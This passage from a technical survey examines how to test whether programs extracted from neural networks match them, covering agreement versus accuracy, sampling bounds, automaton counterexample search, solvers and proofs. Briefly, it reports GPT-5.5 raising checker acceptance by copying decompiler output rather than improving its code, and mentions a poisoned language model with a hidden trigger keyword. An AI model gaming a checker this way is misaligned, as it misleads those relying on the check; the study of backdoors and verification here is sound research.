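where p_N(y) and p_P(y) are the probabilities that the network and the program give to answer y. It is zero if all the probabilities are equal. Here it is about 1.57 for the overconfident program and 0.0008 for the one with the "wrong" top answer. The top answer is probably enough for someone who will only ever use the network's best guess. If the network will choose tokens at random according to its probabilities, as language models often do, the KL divergence is more relevant.

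For tasks with whole-number answers, Zhang and colleagues round the program's output to the nearest whole number. Their program for adding the last two numbers, as printed, computes x + 1.01p, where x is the current number and p the previous one. (The program they tested was more exact, because they shortened its coefficients to two decimal places for printing.) For x = 3 and p = 4, the printed version gives 7.04, which rounds to the correct 7. For x = 3 and p = 80, it gives 83.8, which rounds to 84 instead of 83. So a tester who uses only small numbers would find no mistakes in the printed version.

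The choice of inputs can matter even more for networks that work only on short inputs. A correct counting loop agrees with the counting network described earlier on 100% of test inputs if none is longer than 50, but on only about 41% if the inputs are divided equally among the three length ranges, which extend to 150.

### The network's answers or the right answers

Replacing N(x) in the formula with the correct answer T(x) gives the program's accuracy on the task. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish accuracy from fidelity because the two conflict whenever the original model makes mistakes, which a faithful copy should repeat and an accurate copy should avoid.

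Some recent work checks what was recovered against both the network and the task. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, accept a small network only after checking separately that the formula they extract equals the network and that it equals the rule for the task. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), which describes attempts to reconstruct a network's weights, reports accuracy on the task and agreement with the network in separate columns. Its results also show why testers have to measure agreement directly. One reconstruction recovered the direction of the weights for 807 of 832 hidden units but agreed with the original network on only 58.29% of inputs. Another recovered the direction for 139 of 256 units and agreed on all inputs.

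Accuracy does put limits on agreement. Let a be the program's accuracy and b the network's, on the same inputs. If every input has one right answer and R requires identical answers, then

a + b − 1 ≤ A ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

For the lower limit, the program is wrong on a share 1 − a of the inputs and the network on a share 1 − b. Both are right on all the other inputs, so they agree there. For the upper limit, suppose the network is right more often than the program. Then the network is right and the program is wrong on at least a share b − a of the inputs, so they disagree there. The same reasoning applies if the program is right more often.

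In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) use limits like these to warn against treating higher agreement as evidence of a better copy. They study knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". Two models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither was trained to imitate the other. A model with 55% accuracy can agree with the 95% model on at most 60%. The 75% model therefore has higher agreement, although neither it nor the 55% model is a copy of the 95% model.

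If the network is always right, b is 1 and both limits equal a, so the choice of reference makes no difference. If the program is more accurate than the network, the two must disagree somewhere. Stanton and colleagues saw this with students that had exactly the same design as their teacher, an image classifier. Students trained on a small set of images were more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because they had failed to imitate it.

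Later studies of distillation disagree about how closely a student's accuracy is related to its agreement with its teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students improved more when they agreed more with their teachers, although agreement never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation. A tester therefore can't safely substitute accuracy for agreement unless the network is close to perfect.

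### Scoring programs against the task

Michaud and colleagues wanted programs with the same input-output behavior as their networks, but they counted a task as solved if the program did the task with 100% accuracy. By this standard, their method solved 32 of 62 tasks. It has six steps:

1. **Find a small network that does the task.** The search covers about 75 million possible sizes for the hidden state and for the two small networks f and g. At each size it tries, it trains five networks from different random starts and tests them on 65,536 examples. If none is perfect, it tries a larger size. Once one is perfect, it searches back towards smaller sizes.
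2. **Simplify the weights.** The researchers convert the network to a normal form and round its weights, as described earlier.
3. **Label the hidden states.** They run the network on its training examples and collect the hidden states. Clusters can stand for bits, as in binary addition. If the states lie on a regular grid, they can stand for whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all differ by multiples of 1.5, so each has the form 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5.
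4. **Make lookup tables.** One table gives the next label for each combination of current label and input, and another gives the output for each label.
5. **Replace the tables with formulas.** For bits, a formula always exists, and the method keeps the shortest it finds. The table for the carry in binary addition has eight rows, one for each combination of the old carry and the two digits. The new carry depends only on how many of the three are 1, so "sum greater than 1" replaces the whole table. For whole numbers, the method first tries a linear formula and then a brute-force search.
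6. **Build and score the program.** The formulas go into a Python template, and the researchers check the program's answers against the correct ones.

The score in step 6 doesn't use the network's answers. This is a reasonable shortcut here because the researchers dropped every task for which they couldn't train a perfect network. So a program that gives the right answer on every tested input also matches the network on those inputs.

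However, some of the "perfect" networks may make rare mistakes, because the search accepted any network that got through at least one test batch without a mistake. A network that makes one mistake per 65,536 inputs has a 37% chance of passing a given batch, and repeated testing makes it more likely to pass at least once. The score doesn't measure whether the recovered programs repeat these mistakes.

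Using only perfect networks also makes failures easier to interpret. The networks had learned all 62 tasks, so the 30 failures come from the extraction. One failed task was to subtract the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. Noise in the hidden states put a few wrong whole numbers in the table, so no formula fitted it. For the tasks of finding the most frequent number so far, the networks seem to have stored continuous quantities, which don't fit into a finite table.

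The researchers gave the same tasks to the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which saw examples of inputs and outputs but no weights. Its programs solved 30 tasks, including 19 of the 32 that the extraction method solved. On those 19 tasks, a program written without any knowledge of the network gets the same perfect score as one derived from the network's hidden states. The score therefore gives no reason to believe that the derived program describes the network better, and any such reason has to come from how the researchers obtained that program.

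### What the Discrete Transformer's error measures

Zhang and colleagues redesigned the network to make extraction easier. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each attention head or small module selects the numbers it needs and appends its result to the list without overwriting anything. As in the method of Friedman and colleagues, each component gradually settles on particular entries during training.

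To turn the trained network into code, they first test whether each head always attends to the position a fixed number of steps back, or to the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They then fit a formula to each module's recorded inputs and outputs and combine the formulas as described earlier, leaving out variables with very small weights.

The formulas are therefore fitted to the network's own behavior, one module at a time. For the complete program, Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is

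RMSE = √( average of (P(x) − reference)² ).

They describe the error as a measure of how faithful the extraction is, which suggests that the reference is the network, but they don't say so. Their figures point to the correct answers instead. During training, the loss is the average squared difference between the network's output and the correct answer, so its square root is the network's own RMSE on the task. For the four tasks on which the programs weren't perfect, the two figures are nearly equal:

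| Task | Program's accuracy | Program's RMSE | Square root of the network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary division by three | 0.67 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Balanced brackets | 0.98 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 0.149 | 0.158 |

If RMSE were measured against the network's outputs, these columns would have no reason to match, because a faithful program would have an RMSE near zero even if the network did the task badly. Some matches are less close. For example, on bitwise OR the program's RMSE is 0.0013 and the network's is 0.024, perhaps because the loss is averaged over three training runs and one of them went badly.

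An error measured against correct answers can still tell us something about agreement. RMSE obeys the triangle inequality, so on the same inputs

RMSE(P, N) ≤ RMSE(P, T) + RMSE(N, T).

For the sum of the last two numbers, the figures on the right are about 0.00008 and 0.00009, so the program and the network differ by at most about 0.0002 on average in this sense. This assumes that the network does about as well on the test inputs as in training. For the magnetic field, the two figures add up to about 21, which is too large to be a useful bound. The program may reproduce the network's bad answers exactly or give completely different bad answers.

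On division and the magnetic field, the programs did about as badly as the networks, so the low scores are probably failures of training and don't show that the extraction failed. To find out whether these programs describe the networks well, someone would have to compare their outputs with the networks' outputs input by input.

Simplifying a program can also make it match the task better but the network less well. Zhang and colleagues extracted x + 1.01p, where p is the previous number, and simplified it to x + p. This is probably harmless, since the network's error on that task was tiny. But if a network did multiply the previous number by 1.01, rounding to 1 would make the program a less accurate description of the network while improving its score against the correct answers.

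### How a correct program can miss every error

Suppose a network is right on 97% of inputs, and someone offers a textbook program that is always right. With a = 1 and b = 0.97, both limits on agreement equal 0.97. The program passes a 90% agreement threshold, even though it disagrees with the network on every input that the network gets wrong.

If a network is at least 90% accurate, a correct program written by someone who never saw it will agree with it on at least 90% of inputs. A 90% agreement threshold therefore can't distinguish that program from one recovered from the network. The correct program can even agree with the network more often than a more informative program does. The table shows two programs tested on 1,000 inputs, of which the network gets 970 right and 30 wrong.

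| Program | Matches where the network is right | Matches where it is wrong | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook program | 970 of 970 | 0 of 30 | 97% |
| Program that repeats the network's errors but has some of its own | 920 of 970 | 30 of 30 | 95% |

The textbook program scores higher, but it would tell users nothing about when the network will fail. The other program would predict every failure, with 50 false alarms.

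A simple remedy is to report agreement separately on the inputs that the network gets wrong. If A_right and A_wrong are the two rates, the overall rate is

A = b · A_right + (1 − b) · A_wrong.

When b is close to 1, A_wrong has almost no influence on A, so it should be reported separately. Measuring A_wrong takes more inputs, but small networks need little compute to run. Finding about 300 errors takes about 10,000 inputs for a network with 97% accuracy and about 300,000 for one with 99.9% accuracy.

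A match on a wrong answer is stronger evidence when more wrong answers are possible. If the only outputs are 0 and 1, each input has only one wrong answer, so a program could match the network's mistakes for unrelated reasons. If the output is a list of numbers, many wrong lists are possible, so repeatedly giving the same one as the network is strong evidence that the program has captured something specific to the network.

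In games, a position often has no single right move, but a network that plays badly can serve the same purpose, as the weak Breakout networks of Goworek and colleagues did.

Stanton and colleagues use another check that doesn't need a list of errors. They train a second student in the same way but from a different teacher, then compare both students with the first teacher. If both agree with it equally often, the agreement probably comes from being good at the task. For recovered programs, a researcher could train a second network on the same task from a different random start, recover a program from it, and compare both programs with the first network. If both programs agree with the first network equally often, the agreement rate isn't evidence of anything particular to that network. The extraction could still have succeeded, because the two networks might have learned the same rule.

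### A parity program worked by hand

One of the programs from the Discrete Transformer is short enough to check by hand. Given a list of bits, it should output 1 if the current bit x differs from the previous bit p, and 0 if they are the same. Two attention heads in the network both fetch the previous bit. After combining their weights, the printed program is:

```
m      = 3.57 * (p - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
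output = -0.56 * m + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * p
```

For p = 0 and x = 1, the product of the brackets is −0.41 × 0.59 = −0.2419. Multiplying by 3.57 and subtracting 0.61 gives m = −1.474. The output is then 0.825 + 0.17 = 0.995, which rounds to 1. The other cases work the same way:

| p | x | m | Output | Rounded | Bitwise XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.010 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.474 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
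| 1 | 0 | −1.474 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.633 | −0.014 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8.415 | −4.03 | −4 | 0 |

Bitwise XOR, in the last column, compares two numbers digit by digit in binary and writes 1 wherever the digits differ. On single bits, this is the rule the program should follow. After rounding, the printed program is right on all four pairs of bits, which are the only inputs the task allows. Without rounding, its RMSE over the four pairs is about 0.008, thousands of times larger than the reported 0.0000012. The difference comes from shortening the coefficients to two decimals.

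The failure on (2, 2) is easier to understand after multiplying out the brackets:

output ≈ 0.006 + 0.990(x + p) − 1.999xp.

This is close to x + p − 2xp, the simplified formula that Zhang and colleagues give. That formula equals XOR when x and p are bits, but it is a different function for other numbers.

XOR is the rule the researchers had in mind, but the network was only ever given zeros and ones, so the correct answers on bits don't show what it returns for (2, 2). The network could return 0, −4 or anything else, and the program describes it well on that input only if their outputs match. The last row is therefore not evidence that the program misdescribes the network.

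For large enough inputs, however, the program and the network must disagree if the network's modules use ReLU units, as Zhang and colleagues suggest they can. If every number in a list is t, the attention heads fetch t whichever positions they attend to. A module with a finite number of ReLU units computes a function made up of straight pieces, so the network's output follows a single straight line once t is large enough. The program's output contains the term −1.999t², and is about −180 for t = 10 and about −19,794 for t = 100. No straight line can stay close to this curve, so the difference between network and program grows without limit.

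A formula without a product could avoid this problem. On bits, |x − p| also gives the right answer, and ReLU units can compute it exactly for all numbers, since

|x − p| = max(0, x − p) + max(0, p − x).

For (2, 2) it gives 0, as XOR does, but for (1, 2) it gives 1 while XOR gives 3. All three formulas get a perfect score on bits. If the network will only receive bits, the choice of formula affects only how easy the program is to read. If it might receive other numbers, the tester needs to test some of those too and compare the program's outputs with the network's.

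### What a perfect score says about untested draws

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from D and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is q, the chance of this happening is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have found at least one disagreement more than 95% of the time. In this sense, a perfect score bounds the rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence.

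| Inputs without a disagreement | Upper bound on the disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 49,189 | 0.006% |

The last row uses the number of Breakout states on which Goworek and colleagues found perfect agreement. If those states were independent draws, the disagreement rate would be at most about 0.00006, or one state in 16,000. The first row applies to the network with 30 errors in 1,000 inputs. A program that reproduces all 30 errors could still differ from the network on up to about a tenth of the inputs that the network gets wrong.

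But states from a game are usually not independent. In Breakout, the ball moves a short distance at each step and most bricks stay where they are, so each state is nearly a copy of the one before. Ten thousand states from one long game might contain only a few distinct situations. If the 49,189 states came from 50 games, and each game contained either many disagreements or none, the effective number of draws would be closer to 50, and the bound would be about 6% of games.

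Goworek and colleagues also had the programs and the network play 1,000 games each, and all averaged a score of 502.9. Whole games are closer to independent draws if they start differently or involve chance. If a program had matched the network on every move in all 1,000 games, the bound would be 0.3% of games. The equal averages make such a match likely but don't establish it, because a different move may not change the score.

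Small disagreement rates can also add up over a long run. If a program differs from the network with probability q at each step, independently, the chance of at least one difference in T steps is

1 − (1 − q)ᵀ.

With q = 0.00006, this is about 6% for 1,000 steps and 45% for 10,000. The program would then be extremely accurate on individual steps but unreliable for predicting whether the network will finish a long game without making a particular mistake.

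The first difference may also lead to others, because a different move can take the program to positions unlike the tested ones, where the measured rate no longer applies.

How long a mistake lasts depends on what the program stores. A parity program, which reports whether a list has had an odd number of ones so far, stores one bit. If it updates that bit wrongly, every later answer is wrong until another mistake changes it back. The plain program for the sum of the last five numbers stores only those five, so a wrong value disappears after five steps. If each program made a mistake in 0.006% of its updates, the sum would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, while the parity answer would be wrong about half the time over a long enough run. The lists in the benchmark of Michaud and colleagues have only 10 or 20 items, too few for this difference to show.

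## Agreement beyond the tested inputs: counterexamples and proof

After n random inputs without a disagreement, a tester can bound the disagreement rate at about 3/n, but still doesn't know where any remaining disagreements are. They might all involve the kind of input that matters most. To rule that out, the tester has to search for disagreements deliberately or prove that there are none.

### A network comes without a test suite

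In the Java study, programmers who knew the code wrote the tests, but a trained network comes with at most its training data. Those examples show which inputs were common in training, but nobody chose them to distinguish between possible rules.

Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2025) point out in *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers* that people who use decompilers rarely have a test suite either. Generating tests automatically is hard, because a function may require a carefully ordered data structure or an open network connection, and running malware can be dangerous. Neural networks are easier to test in these respects. Any list of tokens up to the maximum length is a valid input, and running a small network is safe and takes little compute, so the main difficulty is choosing which inputs to run.

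The tester also has to decide whether to test inputs outside the training range. If a test activates an input that was never active during training, the output depends partly on that input's random starting weights, whose effect a short program is unlikely to reproduce. Someone who only wants to predict the network in its usual setting can leave such inputs out of the domain. A safety auditor has less freedom to do so, because a domain of ordinary text might never include a trigger like the keyword that Goworek and colleagues' poisoned language model reacted to.

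### What coverage could mean

Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests run. Hu, Wang and Leach (2026), in *Revisiting Re-executability*, measured coverage for C functions that each came with ten tests. On average, the tests covered 81.8% of lines and 74.7% of branches. Inputs from an automated search covered 96.2% and 92.9%.

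Line coverage is useless for a network, because the network does the same multiplications for every input and a single test runs all of its code. A tester could instead check whether each ReLU unit has been both on (with a positive output) and off. Take the two-unit network from earlier and a program that someone might recover from it:

N(x) = 2 · max(0, x − 1) + 3 · max(0, 4 − x)

P(x) = 10 − x if x ≤ 4, and 2x − 2 otherwise

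Suppose the tests are x = 3 and x = 5. The network and the program both return 7 for x = 3 and 8 for x = 5, and the tests run both branches of the program. But the network's first unit is on in both tests. It is off only when x is below 1, and for x = 0 the network returns 12 while the program returns 10. The program has no branch for this case, so full coverage of the program couldn't reveal the omission, but tests that switch each of the network's units both on and off could.

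Testing each unit both on and off is still a weak requirement, because the units act in combination. N is a straight line between the points where a unit switches, so it has three pieces: below 1, from 1 to 4, and above 4. If a program is also a straight line on each piece, agreement at two points per piece, or six tests in all, proves that the two functions are equal everywhere. Larger networks have far too many pieces to test this way. The Breakout network has 64 hidden units and so up to 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, on-off patterns, although many may be impossible.

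### Wrong code that passes its tests

Hu and colleagues also measured how often decompiled code is wrong even though it passes its tests. They compiled 120 C functions for two types of processor at four optimization levels, which made 960 decompilation tasks. A language model then repaired the output of the decompiler Ghidra until it passed all ten tests.

Hu and colleagues looked for remaining differences with symbolic execution, which treats an input as an unknown instead of giving it a value. For each path through the code, the tool records the condition for taking that path and a formula for the result. A solver then searches for input values that meet these conditions and make the original and the recovered code give different results. Hu and colleagues ran both programs on each such input and counted only the differences that occurred. Symbolic execution found differences in 4.5% of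 the candidates that had passed all ten tests. Fuzzing, which tries many generated inputs, found them in 2.4%.

The true share is probably higher, because many comparisons ran out of time. By the end of the repairs, 97.2% of tasks had code that passed the tests, but only 56.5% had code for which a complete comparison also found no difference. However, some of the differences may involve inputs that never occur in normal use.

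Their motivating example is a function that checks whether a request fits inside a block of memory. The recovered version adds the request's starting position to its length and compares the sum with the size of the block. The sum is a 32-bit number, so it returns to 0 after 4,294,967,295. A request of length 1 that starts at the last possible position has a sum of 0, so the recovered code accepts it while the original rejects it. For requests of length 100, only 100 of the 4.3 billion starting positions cause this error, about one in 43 million. Random tests would almost certainly miss them, but a solver can work backwards from the condition that the two versions give different results.

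### Errors in the checker

The errors a checker reports can also come from faults in the checker itself. In *D-Helix*, Zou, Khan and colleagues used symbolic execution to test the decompilers Ghidra and angr without source code or test suites. They decompiled about 93,000 functions and could recompile and analyze about 52,500 of them. Their tool flagged 4,515 as wrong, including 443 of the 36,628 from Ghidra (1.2%) and 4,071 of the 15,877 from angr (26%). In one case, Ghidra had changed the condition "less than 128" to "less than −128". The variable could only hold values from −128 to 127, so the condition went from always true to never true.

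Zou and colleagues checked 200 functions per decompiler by hand to see how reliable these flags were. Their tool had an F1 score of about 97%, which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of errors it caught. All the errors it missed arose because it relied on the decompiler's own account of each function's inputs and return type, where a mistake could affect both sides of the comparison. A tester of networks would make a similar mistake by taking the input domain from the recovered program. For example, someone who tested the ten-step addition program only on ten-digit numbers would not notice that the network accepts other lengths.

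Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026), in *Faultless*, describe a checker for C functions recovered by language models. It reports two functions as equivalent only if it can prove it. The researchers compared its verdicts with the results of unit tests on 881 pairs of functions:

| | Proved equivalent | Not proved equivalent | Checker crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 525 | 81 | 168 |
| Tests failed | 6 | 70 | 31 |

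Dramko and colleagues attribute the 81 apparently wrong passes in the first row to the checker, which fails to prove many true equivalences. On 1,565 pairs of unoptimized code that should have been equivalent by construction, it proved only 805, failed on 495 and crashed on 265. The researchers examined 30 such rejections by hand. Four were real differences that the decompiler had introduced, 17 came from bugs, data problems or unsupported features, and nine came from basic limits of the method. The table therefore isn't evidence that passing tests overstates equivalence, although the differences confirmed by Hu and colleagues are.

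The six pairs in the bottom left corner are more informative about the checker, because a failed test is normally a counterexample that shows the proof of equivalence is wrong. Five of the six proofs were wrong, and in the sixth case the test was wrong. Four of the five errors came from a gap in how the checker handles memory that a loop writes to, which can lead it to accept a function that fills a list with zeros as equivalent to one that fills it with ones.

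Recovered code can also get worse when a language model revises it to pass a checker. Dramko and colleagues used Faultless to compare GPT-5.5's code with the output of an ordinary decompiler, and sent the reported problems back to the model. The share of functions the checker accepted rose from 73.5% to 92.1%, but the share it could match to the original source rose only from 55.9% to 58.2%. Part of the rise in acceptance came from GPT-5.5 copying the ordinary decompiler's hard-to-read output, in extreme cases almost exactly. Rewarding a model only for matching a network would similarly encourage it to write a program that loads the weights.

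Extraction methods also need testing on varied networks, since a method that works on one group of networks may fail on another. Yang and Nagy, in *BIN2WRONG*, tested decompilers by varying the source code, compiler, optimizations and file format together, whereas earlier tools had kept some of these factors fixed. They found 48 new errors in seven decompilers, and developers have confirmed 30 of them. A similar test of an extraction method would vary the networks' size, architecture, training data and random initialization.

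### Searching for counterexamples with an automaton

For recurrent networks, researchers can search for disagreements while they recover the program. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) did this in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. Their networks read a string and accept or reject it, and the recovered program is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that does the same.

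They used L*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two kinds of query to build an automaton. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string, and can be answered by running the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network. If it doesn't, the answer must include a string on which they differ. Running the network alone can't answer an equivalence query, because there are infinitely many strings.

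Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by making a second, rougher automaton from the network's hidden states. At first, all hidden states belong to one group. The search then works as follows:

1. Explore the proposed automaton and the groups of hidden states in parallel, following the same strings through both. If the network and the proposed automaton disagree on a string along the way, return it as a counterexample.
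2. Look for two strings, w₁ and w₂, that lead to the same group but to different states of the proposed automaton.
3. Find an ending s for which the automaton accepts one of w₁s and w₂s and rejects the other. Such an ending exists because L* always proposes an automaton with no redundant states.
4. Run the network on both extended strings. If it disagrees with the automaton on either, return that string as a counterexample, and L* will revise the automaton.
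5. If the network agrees with the automaton on both, the group has mixed together hidden states that behave differently. Split it and start exploring again.

The search ends when it finds no more conflicts or runs out of time. Every counterexample is genuine because the network itself has processed the string.

The researchers trained one network to recognize simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds.

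These counterexamples reveal errors in both the automaton and the network. The proposed automaton rejected `25.net` but the network accepted it, so the automaton misdescribed the network. The network was also wrong, because `25.net` isn't an email address. A search that compared the automaton only with the definition of an email address would have missed this string, because both reject it.

After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton for this network whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The researchers suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned. The failed extraction still showed that the network's perfect test score was misleading.

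Two networks trained on balanced brackets, with letters in between, gave better results. Each proposed automaton was right up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample extended that depth by one level. The final automata handled eight levels and agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings. Random sampling in place of the search produced automata that handled only two or three levels and agreed on 87% and 94%. One of the last counterexamples from the search was an unbalanced string that one of the networks wrongly accepted.

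### When an automaton is exact

The search can end without a counterexample even if the automaton is wrong. The proposed automaton and the grouped hidden states are both guesses about the network. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) repeats the original researchers' warning that two guesses can agree without being right. In one experiment, Weiss and colleagues' search accepted a two-state automaton that described the network poorly.

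There may also be no automaton that matches the network exactly. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that a network can do well on a language that an automaton can recognize and still not be equivalent to any automaton. On a real computer, every recurrent network has finitely many hidden states, because each number has finitely many digits. But 50 hidden numbers of 32 bits each allow up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, too many for this to be of much practical use.

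An exact match can be proved if hidden states merge. If two strings leave a network in exactly the same hidden state, the network will give the same outputs for any continuation of them, as *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) explains. A list of the hidden states reached so far is complete if every further symbol leads from each listed state to one already on the list. The automaton built from these states then matches the network on strings of every length.

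In trained networks, hidden states may be close without being identical. A proof can still work if the network keeps each state inside a small region. Here is an invented example of a recurrent network with a single hidden number h, which starts at 0. It reads bits and should report whether any of them has been a 1:

z = 3h + 3x − 1
new h = 1.02 · max(0, z) − 1.01 · max(0, z − 1)
output = 1 if h > 0.5, otherwise 0

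Let "no" be the region from −0.1 to 0.1 and "yes" the region from 0.9 to 1.1. Four checks cover every possible step:

| Old h | Input x | Range of z | Range of new h | New region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | −1.3 to −0.7 | 0 | No |
| No | 1 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.027 to 1.033 | Yes |
| Yes | 0 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.027 to 1.033 | Yes |
| Yes | 1 | 4.7 to 5.3 | 1.057 to 1.063 | Yes |

The network starts in the "no" region and every step takes it to the correct region, so it agrees with the two-state program on lists of any length. For binary addition, Michaud and colleagues found clusters in the hidden states they observed on training examples. To turn those clusters into a proof, someone would need to draw regions around them and check that every point in each region moves to the correct region, including points that no example has reached.

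Other methods are approximate. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) first converts the attention of a one-layer transformer into an exactly equivalent recurrent network, then approximates the result with an automaton that has numerical weights. The equivalence theorem covers only the first step, just as the exactness theorem of Huang and colleagues doesn't cover pruning.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) follows a model's possible outputs token by token, drops the unlikely continuations, and proves a bound on the error this causes. Such bounds are possible because dropping outcomes with a total probability of 0.02 can't change the probability of any event by more than 0.02.

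A user may also need to know only whether a network has one particular property. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes how to check such a property without first recovering a complete automaton. For the email network, a useful property would be that every accepted string contains an @ sign, which would be false if the network accepts `25.net`.

### Running every input

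If the input domain is small enough, a tester can prove equivalence by running the program and the network on every input. The addition task of Michaud and colleagues takes two lists of ten bits, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each test batch in that study had 65,536 examples, so a full check would have needed only as many runs as sixteen batches.

The cost grows very quickly with length and vocabulary. The table assumes a billion runs per second, which is generous for most networks.

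| Domain | Number of inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 0.001 seconds |
| 46 bits | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 20 hours |
| 3 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 35 hours |
| 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 9.5 × 10⁹³ | 3 × 10⁷⁷ years |

A vocabulary of 50,000 is about the size of GPT-2's. Each additional token multiplies the work by 50,000, so faster computers hardly help.

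The Breakout network has 600 binary inputs, which allow about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ combinations, most of them impossible boards. That is too many to test, so the claim that the recovered programs match the network even on impossible boards must rest on an argument about the weights. Such an argument can be short when the units act as switches. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 10a + 10b − 15) depends on only two of the 600 inputs, so it has only four cases to check.

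### Asking a solver for a disagreement

A solver can check many inputs at once. The tester describes the program P, the network N and the domain as mathematical conditions, then asks the solver for an input x in the domain such that P(x) ≠ N(x). The solver may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

For the two-unit network and the program that lacked a case, the solver can consider the three pieces separately:

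- If x is below 1, the network returns 12 − 3x and the program returns 10 − x. These differ for every x below 1, so the solver can return x = 0 as a counterexample.
- If x is from 1 to 4, both return 10 − x.
- If x is above 4, both return 2x − 2.

If the domain contains only numbers of 1 or more, the first case can't occur, and the other two prove that the program is exact for every one of its infinitely many inputs.

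This approach suits ReLU networks because each unit is either off or passes its input through unchanged, so every case involves only simple arithmetic. However, the number of cases can double with each unit. A solver can often discard many cases at once, for example when a unit is always on in the domain, but it may still take far too long for a network with thousands of units. Attention is harder to describe than ReLU units because it uses exponentials and division.

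The program must also be in a form the solver can handle. Short formulas and lookup tables are suitable, but Python code with complicated loops may not be. Hu and colleagues faced this problem with ordinary software and had to limit the number of paths and the time spent on each comparison.

### A correct program and a matching program

Michaud and colleagues wanted programs that are easier to verify than networks, and they verified their addition program in Dafny, a programming language whose tools can check a program against a written specification. Such a proof shows that the program adds correctly, but not that it matches the network.

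The mathematics behind such a proof is short. At position i, the program adds the bits sᵢ and tᵢ to a carry cᵢ, writes a digit dᵢ and passes on a new carry cᵢ₊₁. Because it carries in the usual way,

dᵢ + 2cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ + sᵢ + tᵢ.

Multiply this by 2ⁱ and add up the ten positions. Every carry except the last appears on both sides and cancels. If S and T are the two input numbers and R is the number that the program writes, what remains is

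R + 1,024 · c₁₀ = S + T.

The program therefore gives the correct sum, except that it drops the carry out of the tenth position.

The network's weights don't appear anywhere in this argument, which would be equally valid for a program that a student wrote by hand.

Proving that the network meets the same specification as the program would show that the two agree on every input, because the specification allows only one answer for each. For ten-digit binary addition, running the network on all 1,048,576 inputs would be enough to check this. If the network makes any mistakes, it doesn't meet the specification, and the program has to be compared with the network directly.

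### Proofs built on an explanation

Researchers can also prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does this for small transformers that return the largest number in a list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier program takes the weights and an explanation of how the network works, and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation should let the verifier guarantee a high minimum with little computation.

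For example, a network might be trained to output the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Running it on every list would give its exact accuracy without any explanation of how it works, but would take 64⁴ = 16,777,216 runs. One explanation might be that the attention step focuses on the largest number and copies it to the output. In a one-layer transformer without position information, each attention score depends on only two of the numbers, so a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores covers all the lists. A proof can use this table to find the least attention the largest number could receive, then check whether that is always enough to produce the right answer.

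The proof that takes less computation gives a weaker guarantee, because it has to assume that every small deviation from the explanation pushes the answer in the wrong direction. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and the explanation leaves out 100 small terms that each lie between −0.01 and 0.01. In the worst case they add up to 1, so the proof fails. If the terms were independent and evenly spread over that range, their sum would typically be only about 0.06, and the network would almost always be right. Gross and colleagues call these terms "structureless errors" and say the way they accumulate is a key obstacle. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates for typical cases.

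A lower bound on the network's accuracy is also a lower bound on its agreement with a correct textbook program, but that program may reproduce none of the network's errors. A verifier could compare the network's answers with a recovered program's answers instead of the correct ones, and so bound agreement even for a program that reproduces the network's mistakes.

The networks in this study had one attention layer and no feed-forward step or layer normalization. An important part of the proof, about how the network turns the attended token into an answer, still took a lot of computation to check. The researchers also say that the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight into the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* lists later work from 2024 and 2025 that uses the same method.

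### What a verified decompiler has to work with

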